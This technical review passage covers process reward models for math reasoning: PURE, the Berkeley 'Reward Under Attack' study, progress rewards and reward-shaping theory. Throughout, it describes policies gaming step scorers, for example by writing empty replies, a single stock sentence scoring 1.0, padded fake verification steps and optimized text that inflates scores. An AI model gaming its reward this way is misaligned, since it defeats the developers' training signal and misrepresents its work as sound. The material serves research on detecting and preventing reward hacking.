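| AMC23 | 47.5 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 | +4.50 |
| Average | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 | +5.0 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from AMC23, where the mixed-reward model solved nine more of the 40 competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, it led by an average of only 0.6 points. It solved one fewer of the 30 problems on AIME24.

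The AMC23 result also looks like an outlier among the researchers' own runs. *Logs of PURE* lists four versions of the mixed reward for this model:

| Training problems | With known answers | AMC23 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 72.5 | 50.9 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 82.5 | 53.3 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 65.0 | 48.3 |
| 80,000 | 8,000 | 67.5 | 49.4 |

Using 800 answers worked better than using 80 or 8,000. According to the logs, this shows that more data or more known answers don't always help, but chance explains the result at least as well. All four versions match or beat the outcome check's 48.3, so step scores may well have helped, but probably by less than five points.

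The scores also come from the best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The researchers saved one every 50 steps, so a 500-step run gives about ten to choose from, and the best of ten noisy scores is usually higher than a typical one. This selection matters most for the PRM-only model, which averaged 49.3, slightly more than the model trained with the outcome check. The PRM-only model trained without known answers, but picking a checkpoint from before the hacking required benchmark problems with known answers.

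For the other two base models, the mixed reward beat the outcome check by 3.8 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 2.7 points (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), and these gains depended less on one benchmark. However, the mixed-reward Qwen2.5-7B model averages 47.6 in the main results but 45.6 in a later comparison of temperatures. The five scores behind the 45.6 average are the same as the PRM-only model's scores in the main results, so one of the rows may be a copying mistake. If 45.6 is correct for the mixed reward, the gain is 1.8 points.

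The researchers also report that runs with a PRM reached the same MATH500 accuracy as runs with the outcome check in about 30% as many training steps. Total compute does not fall by the same proportion, because a second 7-billion-parameter model has to score every solution. A baseline model trained with PRIME, which learns its step rewards from outcome checks, averaged 48.9.

### An independent rerun

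Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ran PURE's code on the same three base models with three random seeds each. They used a new PRM, built from a general 14-billion-parameter model and trained on PRM800K's human labels.

Policies trained from all three base models exploited this PRM, even when training included known answers for 10% of the problems. With the PRM alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted for several hundred. After collapsing, the models wrote empty or extremely short replies, and the PRM gave these a reward of about 0.65. In one run, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed sooner with the known answers than without them.

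The minimum and a few known answers therefore don't protect every PRM. The rerun used a different PRM, so it doesn't show that PURE's results were wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues also point out that a larger share of known answers or different weights might have worked better. A second PRM, which they trained without labels, was harder to exploit.

Their results also show that the PRM with human labels was useful until the policy exploited it. At the last checkpoint before the collapse, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with the mixed reward averaged 46.5 on MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, compared with 43.2 at the end of training with the outcome check.

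### Bounded rewards and faulty scores

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking to noise in the PRM's scores, possibly caused by too few step labels, whereas Cheng and colleagues mainly blame summing the scores. The two explanations are compatible. Clip, Delta and taking the minimum all limit how much reward a policy can gain by repeating a step, but none of them corrects a high score for a reply that doesn't answer the question.

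*PAPO* (2026) describes such a case. After 1,000 training steps using only process rewards from a judging language model, a policy's accuracy on OlympiadBench fell to 2.4%. On hard problems, it drifted into filler or wrote out a memorized solution to a different, simple problem, where the judge would find every step properly executed. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests more systematically whether ordinary reinforcement learning finds such weaknesses.

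Another approach is to stop using the step scores before the policy learns to exploit them. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of a video-editing agent, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened this problem. On the first three types of task, the agent then averaged 0.568, while an agent trained on the outcome reward alone averaged 0.559.

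## Testing step scorers under pressure: the 2026 Berkeley study

*Reward Under Attack*, a March 2026 study by Berkeley researchers, tests how reliable PRM scores remain when they become an optimization target. It covers Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, all openly released. The researchers edited finished solutions, then optimized extra text to raise the scores, and then trained a policy with a PRM as its only reward. In training, the scores rose above 0.8 while the policy solved almost none of the problems. The researchers conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than sound reasoning, but their results support this better for Skywork's PRM than for Qwen's.

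### Rewording and damaging solutions

The first stage uses PRM-BiasBench, a test set the researchers introduced in an earlier version of *Reward Under Attack*. It applies eight kinds of edits to solutions from ProcessBench. Four change the wording but not the mathematics. The other four remove the question, replace it with a different one, change its numbers, or insert an unsupported assumption into the solution.

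In one problem, Jeff works 3 miles from home and walks there and back five times a week. Changing the question to 8 miles and seven times a week makes the original solution wrong, because it still uses the old numbers. A language model made the edits, GPT-4o checked them, and the researchers inspected the edits that changed a score by more than 0.5.

The table gives the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

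| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| question swapped | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| unsupported assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording the reasoning barely changed the scores, but introducing errors lowered them. Scores from Qwen's PRM fell sharply when numbers were changed or unsupported assumptions were added. Scores from Skywork's PRM fell about half as much for changed numbers and only slightly for unsupported assumptions.

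The paper is inconsistent about which PRM is worse at detecting a swapped question. The text names Qwen's, but in the summary table Qwen's scores fall by more than Skywork's. The text may be comparing score drops within each PRM, since a swapped question lowers Qwen's scores much less than an unsupported assumption does, and the opposite is true for Skywork's. A figure caption also describes Qwen's PRM as missing unsupported assumptions, which is hard to reconcile with the average drop of 0.78 in its scores.

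A solution to the wrong question can still earn a lot of reward after its score drops by 0.32. Qwen's scores fell by an average of 0.85, so they must have started at an average of at least 0.85. If the researchers swapped the questions of similar solutions, those solutions still averaged at least 0.53 after the 0.32 drop. A policy could exploit this by writing a correct solution to an easier problem, as the policy in *PAPO* did when a language model scored its steps.

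Removing the question is a less convincing test than replacing it, because a solution's reasoning can be sound without the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had already tried both edits on Skywork's PRMs. They used the 7-billion-parameter version to choose among 16 solutions per problem, which raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 67.4%. Accuracy was still 67.2% without the question, but only 64.7% with another problem's question. Skywork's PRM therefore does detect when a question and solution don't match. Xu and colleagues didn't test Qwen's PRM, so their results don't show which of the two is weaker.

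### Extra steps and the choice of average or minimum

The finding that harmless edits barely affect scores applies to rewording, not to adding steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant steps that restated or checked earlier work. This raised the score from Qwen's PRM by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions, without changing the final answers. The 10% is relative to the original score, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts. Half of the solutions they generated contained a deliberate error, which probably gave many of them low starting scores.

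A solution's score also depends on how the user combines its step scores. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, took correct GSM8K solutions, replaced the answers with wrong ones and padded the solutions with confident verification steps. When they averaged the step scores from Qwen's PRM, 44 of the padded solutions scored higher than the correct originals, by up to 0.294. Only one did when they used the minimum step score, which extra steps can't raise.

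With Qwen's PRM, the Berkeley researchers used the lowest step score as the solution's score. In their second stage, they optimized added text to raise the PRMs' scores, and this had little success against Qwen's. The text that worked best on the smallest Skywork PRM raised its average score on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. On the 7-billion-parameter PRMs, text of the same length raised Skywork's average by 0.06 and lowered Qwen's by 0.04.

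The paper's summary describes attacks that raise scores up to fourfold and carry over to new problems, but this happened only with the smallest PRM. The test was also small, and the researchers placed the text differently for Qwen's PRM, so the comparison between the two families is rough.

### Training with a PRM as the only reward

In the third stage, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems. They ran the training once with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and once with Qwen's PRM, and gave no reward for right answers. They wanted to see whether ordinary training would expose the PRMs' weaknesses without a designed attack.

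With Skywork's PRM, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that looked like careful mathematics but were wrong.

With Qwen's PRM, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

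PURE's policies had also ended up producing nearly empty replies, probably for a similar reason. An empty opening contains no error for the PRM to penalize, and on problems this hard, most attempts to add mathematics would have introduced an error.

Models evidently had more to gain from writing at length when Skywork's PRM scored them. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues also found that the scores of Skywork's smaller PRM changed most when they deleted all the working and kept only the final answer. This is suggestive at best, because they measured the size of the change and not its direction.

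### How much of the gain came from style?

The researchers then tested how much of the reward from Skywork's PRM came from the trained policy's writing style. They had the policy solve AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the PRM responded only to the mathematics, the scores should have stayed about the same.

| Solutions | Average score |
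|---|---|
| policy before training | 0.246 |
| trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| trained policy | 0.641 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43%, of the gain. The researchers attribute that 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

The policy never solved more than about 4% of its training problems, so most of the content that earned the 57% must have belonged to wrong solutions, and that share of the gain should not be read as better reasoning. The 43% measures only how much of the gain depended on wording. The share due to reward hacking is probably much larger.

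The figure is also approximate. Rewording may lower a score for reasons unrelated to what the policy learned, and the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which would have shown how large this effect is. In the first stage, rewording lowered the scores from Skywork's larger PRM by an average of 0.02. If it lowers the smaller PRM's scores on ordinary text by the same amount, the share attributed to style falls to about 38%.

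This result makes the first stage look less reassuring, because a policy can learn to exploit style even from a PRM that passed a test of robustness to style. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changed their scores, but rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered theirs by 0.169. The two tests used different sizes of PRM, which may explain part of the gap. But training also favors phrasing that the PRM overrates, and ordinary solutions may contain very little of it.

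### Are PRMs fluency detectors?

The researchers call current PRMs "fluency detectors". In the earlier version of their paper, they reported only that PRMs can overlook logical errors in fluent solutions. The stronger description fits Skywork's PRM reasonably well, because that model barely penalized unsupported assumptions and gave high scores to elaborate wrong solutions.

Fluency alone doesn't explain the scores from Qwen's PRM. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution just as fluent, but it lowered the score by an average of 0.85. The sentence that scored 1.0 is fluent, but so were the damaged solutions that scored badly. Unlike them, it makes no mathematical claim. The paper better describes the problem the PRMs share, which is that they respond to local features, such as fluency and the correctness of a step, but don't detect whether the solution as a whole is valid or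 making progress.

Another possibility is that a PRM judges reasoning fairly well on text like its training data, but badly on the unfamiliar text that a policy learns to write during training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that superficial signs of quality dominate the score on such unfamiliar text. PRMs can also struggle with unfamiliar text when no policy is training against them. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues found in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* that PRMs improved the results of mathematics models trained to follow instructions, but did not help reasoning models and sometimes made their results worse.

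The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If a PRM mostly measures fluency, it needs different training from the start, but if it fails mainly on unfamiliar text, training it on examples of that text might be enough.

### A small policy and very hard problems

The high scores for wrong solutions are clear evidence that training exploited the PRMs. The low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model might have learned little from AIME problems under any reward. If it solved them 3% of the time and GRPO sampled eight solutions per problem, all eight would fail in 78% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups under an outcome check. The researchers didn't train a policy with an outcome check, so their study can't separate the effect of the PRM from the difficulty of the problems.

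Hard problems also make reward hacking more likely. A policy that can solve some of its problems can raise its score by solving more, but one that solves almost none has to rely mainly on the PRM's mistakes. In a small example from *PAPO*, the policy drifted into filler on harder problems but did about as well as the comparison models on easier ones, although some of its correct solutions were needlessly long.

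The closest comparison with easier problems is Gadetsky and colleagues' rerun of PURE, which used MATH problems. They trained a Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B policy with the PRM alone, and it averaged 45.8% on three benchmarks before it began to exploit the PRM, compared with 43.2% for training with the outcome check. The policy was the same size as the Berkeley one but specialized in mathematics, so easier problems may not be the only reason it did better.

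### Proposed repairs

The Berkeley researchers recommend testing a PRM by training a policy against it before using it in real training runs. They also suggest, but did not test, adversarial training, ensembles of PRMs with different weaknesses, and combining PRMs with outcome checks.

Some evidence supports adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the PRM's training data. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on the padded solutions that had fooled it, then searched for new ones. In one repetition, the number of successful attacks fell from 44 to one. But the new search used the same five kinds of edits as the old one, and a policy in training isn't limited to those. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* instead trains the PRM against an opponent, because a PRM trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss new ones.

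Adding an outcome check would make right answers worth more, but it might not rescue a policy that rarely finds them. Suppose a solution earns its lowest step score plus 1 if the answer is right, and that the lowest score is typically 0.9 in a right solution and 0.3 in a wrong one. These numbers are invented, but the empty opening earns 1.0, as it did in the Berkeley study. A policy that solves a problem with probability p then earns on average

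1.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 1.6p

This exceeds 1.0 only if p is above 44%. Doubling the weight of the outcome check lowers the threshold to 27%. For a policy that succeeds 3% of the time, the weight would have to be about 23 before an honest attempt scored higher than the empty sentence. Checking against a known answer therefore protects training best on problems that the policy can already solve fairly often. A reward for progress would give the empty sentence close to zero, since the sentence barely changes the chance of success.

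## Rewarding progress instead of correctness

Setlur and colleagues, at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, argue that a step's reward should depend only on how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate this chance with a separate model, the *prover*, and add the step rewards to the outcome reward. In their experiments, this worked better than the outcome reward alone. But the mathematics of reward shaping shows that the benefit depends on crediting each step only for its own progress, not for that of later steps.

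### Progress as an advantage

Suppose the prover solves a problem 30% of the time from the problem statement alone. A policy then writes three steps, and the prover tries to finish the solution after each step. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| restates a given fact | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| finds the key idea | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| makes a slip | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |

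The slip costs little because the prover usually corrects it.

In reinforcement learning terms, progress is an advantage:

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

μ is the prover, s is the problem plus the steps so far, and a is the new step. V^μ(s) is the prover's chance of success from s, averaged over the steps it might write next, and Q^μ(s, a) is its chance after a is added. The chance after one step is also the chance before the next, so a step's advantage is V^μ after the step minus V^μ before it.

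*AutoPSV* (2024) had already measured the change in a model's predicted success from one step to the next, but used it to find the first error and label steps. Setlur and colleagues use the change itself as a reward.

The researchers also tried rewarding the policy with the prover's chance of success rather than the change in that chance. The policy learned to open every solution with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and similar failures appeared across several runs. A capable prover succeeds about as often after this line as before it, so the line received a high reward without contributing anything, whereas a reward for progress would have been about zero.

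### Why the prover should be a different model

The full method weights each step by

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

where π is the policy in training. The first term is the policy's own chance of success after the step, which training can estimate from the outcome of the sampled solution. The second is the step's progress under the prover, and α sets how much it counts.

If the prover is the policy itself, the second term only increases the step size of the ordinary outcome-based update. Subtracting V^π(s) leaves (1 + α) A^π(s, a) and doesn't change the average update, because V^π(s) is the same for every step from a given point. More accurate estimates of A^π could still make the updates less noisy.

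A very weak prover fails after almost any step, so nearly all steps show zero progress. A very strong prover has the same problem because it succeeds after almost any step, even a bad one. The most useful prover succeeds after some of the policy's steps and fails after others.

One way to adjust a prover's strength is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the policy succeeds with probability Q from some point, this *best-of-K* prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Take two possible next steps, after which the policy succeeds 5% and 15% of the time:

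| K | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.478 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.803 | 0.402 |
| 32 | 0.806 | 0.994 | 0.188 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The difference grows at first and then shrinks toward zero as both chances approach 1. A policy that already has a high success rate needs a smaller K, because its chances approach 1 sooner.

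Setlur and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. In simplified form, the improvement is at least proportional to

Var[A^μ] + E[A^μ A^π]

with both terms taken over the steps the policy might write. The variance is large when the prover separates good steps from bad ones. The other term is positive when the prover and policy tend to agree about which steps help, and negative when they disagree. In the table, moving from K = 1 to K = 4 makes the variance about 8.6 times as large. The proof assumes exact values and an idealized update, so it is a guide to choosing provers and not a prediction of training results.

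The bound doesn't require the prover to be better than the policy. A weaker model can help if its successes and failures distinguish steps that look equally promising under the policy. In imitation, by contrast, the student usually can't do much better than its teacher.

The researchers tested the idea on a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens and got a reward only for the whole sequence. With a prover of intermediate strength, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 training iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective. Weaker and stronger provers did not help.

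### Training the verifier from rollouts

Running the prover after every step would make training very slow, so Setlur and colleagues train a *process advantage verifier* (PAV) to predict the result:

1. They sample complete solutions from the prover.
2. They compute a Monte Carlo label for each partial solution, using more rollouts from the prover.
3. They train a language model to predict these labels.
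4. They subtract neighboring predictions to get each step's progress.

For a best-of-K prover, "Rewarding Progress" applies the formula above to the policy's predicted chances of success, which avoids sampling K solutions at every point.

They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on more than 300,000 partial solutions for each policy, with 20 rollouts per partial solution. Labeling more solutions with fewer rollouts each worked better when the sampling budget was small, but more rollouts per step helped more as the budget grew. Dropping everything after the first step from which every rollout failed also helped, much as it had in earlier labeling methods.

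Progress is harder to measure than the chance of success because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. If the true chance is near 0.5, the difference between two 20-rollout estimates has a standard error of about 0.16. The slip in the example, with a progress of −0.05, would be too small to detect from a single pair of estimates. The PAV has to learn such small effects by averaging over many similar steps.

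### Results in search

The first experiments used PAVs to guide beam search on MATH, with fine-tuned Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The search sampled three next steps for each partial solution and kept those with the highest combined score. The prover was the best-of-4 version of each policy.

For the same compute, the PAV search was 8–10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. The paper's abstract gives its compute efficiency as 1.5 to 5 times that of best-of-N, but the results section gives a factor of 10 for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest.

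These figures compare two search procedures as well as two scorers, but two other comparisons on the 9-billion-parameter model separate them. When the researchers used the PAV's combined score only to rank complete solutions, it beat the ORM by about 4%, so roughly half the gain remained without beam search. Progress also helped within beam search, which needed about eight times as much compute when guided only by the policy's chance of success as it did with the PAV.

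Tests of different provers matched the theory. With the smallest policy, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32 at every search size. The 27-billion-parameter policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

### Results in reinforcement learning

The researchers fine-tuned the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models on correct solutions they had sampled, then trained each by reinforcement learning with and without progress rewards. With progress rewards, accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Both gains were more than 7% larger than with outcome rewards alone, although the figure in the abstract is more than 6%. Progress rewards also made training five to six times as *sample-efficient*, meaning it needed about a fifth or a sixth as many sampled solutions.

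The paper isn't entirely clear about the comparison model's reward. Its formula uses the outcome check, but elsewhere the text mentions "sparse ORM rewards", which would come from a learned model. A gain over an outcome check would be more impressive, because a check doesn't make an ORM's mistakes.

The sample-efficiency figure also leaves out the computation needed to label the PAV's training data. The smaller model trained for 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 solutions if each batch held 32 of them. Labeling 300,000 partial solutions with 20 rollouts each takes 6 million rollouts. These rollouts are shorter than full solutions, and a trained PAV can serve several runs, but for a single run, labeling would probably take far more computation than the progress rewards save. The gain in final accuracy is a stronger argument for PAVs, but the PAV was larger than the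 2-billion-parameter policy, so some of that policy's gain may have come from the larger model's knowledge.

The 2-billion-parameter model, before any reinforcement learning, was the best prover for both policies, even though each policy outperformed it within a few updates. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would help further, but they couldn't test this.

Progress rewards also led to more varied solutions. For the smaller model, the chance that at least one of N samples was right was more than 7% higher after training with progress rewards than after outcome training, for every N up to 128. From 64 samples onwards, outcome training did worse on this measure than the original fine-tuned model. The researchers attribute the difference to exploration, since a progress reward can reinforce a good idea even when the solution fails.

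### Potential-based reward shaping

Adding rewards for intermediate progress is much older than language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Extra rewards can make a bad policy look best. The authors identified a form that avoids this, in which the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

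F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The *potential* Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards and is 1 in the mathematics examples here. Adding a reward of this form never changes which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may change the best policy.

They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that did not have this form. For example, suppose training rewarded steps that raise the chance of success but didn't penalize steps that lower it. A policy could then make a mistake that lowers the chance by 0.05, fix it for a reward of 0.05, and repeat. If training also penalized the mistake, the penalty would cancel the reward each time.

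Progress has the safe form, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Over the three steps in the example, the middle values cancel:

(0.30 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.30) + (0.65 − 0.70) = 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35

At the end of the solution, the chance of success is simply the outcome o, either 1 or 0. If the starting chance is Φ₀, progress over the whole solution adds up to o − Φ₀, and the total reward is

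o + α(o − Φ₀) = (1 + α) o − α Φ₀

Every solution to the same problem has the same Φ₀, so its total progress depends only on whether the answer is right. Here, progress sums to 0.70 for any right solution and −0.30 for any wrong one, and padding can't change either sum. But if every step gets credit for all the progress after it, the policy learns no new preference between solutions.

Shaping can still speed up learning by giving the learner a head start on the same task. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of those values.

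### What changes when each step gets only its own progress

Setlur and colleagues avoid this cancellation by crediting each step only with its own progress, much as Delta keeps later scores out of an earlier step's return. Mathematically, they treat the positions that the policy reaches as fixed when they calculate the update.

Suppose the policy finds the key idea but then fails to finish the problem. With α = 1, the key idea and a useless restatement from the same position compare as follows:

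| Step in a failed solution | Credit with later progress included | Credit with own progress only |
|---|---|---|
| key idea | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| restatement | −0.30 | 0 |

If training rewards the key idea with the full sum, later losses cancel its credit. Rewarding the idea only for its own progress makes the policy more likely to produce it again, even though the attempt failed, which gives the policy more chances to learn how to use it.

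This approach no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The prover may be able to finish from a step that the policy can't use, and training would then keep encouraging that step. This is why the lower bound includes a term for agreement between the two models. The risk grows with α, which Setlur and colleagues set to 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger one. With the smaller policy, a gain of 0.40 would add 2.0 to a step's weight, while the policy's own chance of success can add at most 1.

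A learned PAV can also make prediction errors. If the step scores were summed over a whole solution, the errors at intermediate steps would cancel, just as the true values do, but they don't cancel when each step keeps its own score. The researchers list these errors as a limitation and suggest that running the prover directly during training might avoid them.

### Can outcomes replace step rewards?

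The cancellation suggests that outcomes alone may contain the information a policy needs to learn. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a version of this for *offline* learning, where the data come from a fixed policy and the learner can't collect more. In their setting, each step has a true reward. The dataset lists every step's reward under process supervision, but only the sum of those rewards under outcome supervision.

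To recover the missing step rewards, Jia and colleagues fit a function r̂ whose predictions for the steps of each solution add up as closely as possible to the observed total R:

minimize the sum over solutions of (r̂(step 1) + … + r̂(step H) − R)²

Any algorithm designed for step rewards can then use r̂. But r̂ may be accurate only for solutions like those in the data, so the result depends on *coverage*. The coefficient C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the data policy did. If the new policy takes an action twice as often, the ratio for that action is 2.

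The theorem bounds the error in the estimated value of the new policy. With n solutions of H steps each, and with high probability, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) √(C log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Standard methods that learn from step rewards also need data in proportion to C. Outcome supervision therefore needs no more data than step supervision, up to factors polynomial in H.

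C compares single actions in single states rather than whole solutions. For example, if a task has ten steps with two options each, the state records only the current position, the data policy chooses at random, and the new policy always picks the first option, then C is 2. But the new policy's complete sequence of choices is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common as in the data. A bound based on whole sequences would grow exponentially with their length.

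### The idea of the proof

The fitted step rewards could all be wrong and still add up to the correct total. For example, r̂ might overrate one opening by 0.5 and underrate one ending by 0.5. These errors cancel when the two occur together, but a new policy could pair that opening with a different ending, and the total could then be wrong.

The proof rules this out for states that the data policy visits often. What happens after a state depends only on the state, not on how the solution reached it, so the data include different combinations of openings and endings. In the example, some solutions combine the overrated opening with an accurate ending, and r̂'s totals for them are wrong by 0.5. If r̂ fits nearly all the totals, its errors must be about the same for every opening that leads to a given state, and about the same for every ending that follows it.

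The new policy can then recombine openings and endings without creating large errors, except at states where the errors vary. These states must be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often as they appear there.

### Advantages as rewards

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage of any policy μ can serve as the step reward. If J(π) is the true expected reward of a policy π, the expected sum of μ's advantages over π's solutions is J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the same policy maximizes both this sum and the true expected reward. This is the same cancellation as in reward shaping, but averaged over solutions.

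Q-values lack this property. In the paper's counterexample, a learner first chooses left or right and then picks a finish. The best finish earns 1 on the left and 2/3 on the right. The policy μ would go left, but it finishes badly on both sides, earning 0 on the left and 1/2 on the right.

| Route, with its best finish | True reward | Summed Q-values | Summed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
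| right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximizes the summed Q-values goes right and loses a third of the possible reward. The summed advantages match the true rewards exactly, because μ earns 0. Jia and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using estimated Q-values as rewards is theoretically incorrect. Their objection is to adding up Q-values as rewards, so it doesn't apply to ranking finished solutions by their last score.

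The theorem that any policy's advantage will do describes the best policy under a reward that counts every step's advantage, and it assumes that training gets close to that policy. Even a hopeless prover satisfies the theorem, because it shows no progress until the final answer and so reproduces the outcome reward. This need not conflict with Setlur and colleagues' advice to choose the prover carefully, since they chose provers to help a policy find good solutions sooner and used a rule that leaves out later progress.

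### What the theorem leaves open

The polynomial factors can be large. For one pair of comparable algorithms, the upper bound on the data needed is about H³ times as high for the outcome version as for the step-reward version, a factor of 1,000 for ten steps and a million for 100. The real difference may be much smaller, since these are only upper bounds, and Jia and colleagues leave its size as an open question.

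The coverage result is also less helpful for language models. The proof relies on different openings leading to the same state, but a language model's state usually contains all the text so far, so different openings lead to different states. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single actions then essentially becomes coverage of whole sequences. The theorem still implies that the two kinds of supervision need similar amounts of data, but both may need an amount that grows exponentially with sequence length.

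The theorem also uses a narrower definition of process supervision than the one behind human step labels. If the only true reward in a mathematics problem is 1 for a right answer, every step before the last has a true reward of 0, and listing those zeros adds no information. PRM800K's labels are informative because they can mark a false step in a solution that reaches the right answer. So the theorem doesn't show that outcomes could replace such labels when the goal is sound reasoning.

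The theorem also doesn't cover exploration. If the data policy never produces the key idea, C is infinite for any policy that uses it, and the bound gives no guarantee. In March 2025, Jia and colleagues left learning from newly collected data to future work. Setlur and colleagues found their gains in that setting, so the two results are compatible.

The theorem covers how much data a learner needs and assumes the learner can fit r̂ and find a good policy. Jia and colleagues infer that any observed gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms. Even if they are right, step rewards could still be useful in practice, because PPO and GRPO learn from noisy updates and limited samples.

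## Step rewards tied to the outcome check

Policies learn to exploit step scores, but the outcome check is much harder to exploit. PURE combined the two by using a fixed PRM along with known answers for 10% of the problems. Other methods give the outcome check more control over the step scores. PRIME keeps retraining its step scorer on checked answers, PROF uses step scores only to choose which solutions to learn from, and PROGRS changes how a step score counts when the answer is wrong.

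### A step reward without step labels

PRIME relies on a result by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They train an ORM on final-answer labels and then read step scores from it. An ordinary ORM has an extra output for the score. Theirs is a plain language model, and its score for a solution y compares two probabilities:

r(y) = β log [ π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ]

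Here π_φ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and β is a scaling constant, set to 0.05. Training maps r(y) to a value between 0 and 1 and applies the usual ORM loss. The model therefore learns to make right solutions more probable than the reference model does, and wrong ones less probable.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into one term per token:

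r(yₜ) = β log [ π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text) ]

If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 1.5, or 0.020. If the trained model gives it 0.1 instead, the reward is −0.035. A step's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards.

These pieces are meaningful because of what they add up to. Let q be the sum of the token rewards so far, and imagine every way in which the reference model might finish the solution. For each finished solution, the ratio π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) is the ratio so far times the ratio for the ending. Averaging over the reference model's endings cancels the denominator of the second ratio, which leaves the sum of π_φ's probabilities for all possible endings. That sum is 1, so the average equals the ratio so far:

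q = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

E is the average over the reference model's endings, so q is a kind of average of the final scores still possible. Each token's reward is the change in q. Rollout labels estimate a quantity similar to q by sampling, but here q comes directly from the two models' probabilities.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that q lies between the average of the final scores, which corresponds to a soft label, and the highest score, which corresponds to a hard label. A large β brings q close to the average, and a small β brings it close to the maximum. Suppose half of the endings would score 1 and the other half 0. With β at 1, q is 0.62, but with β at 0.05 it is 0.97. If real scores are spread this widely, q hardly penalizes a risky position.

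The equation holds for any two language models, even if one is badly trained. It guarantees that the step rewards agree with the model's score for the whole solution, but that score can still be wrong. Jia and colleagues' theorem on outcome supervision doesn't rule this out, because its coverage assumption is very hard to meet for text.

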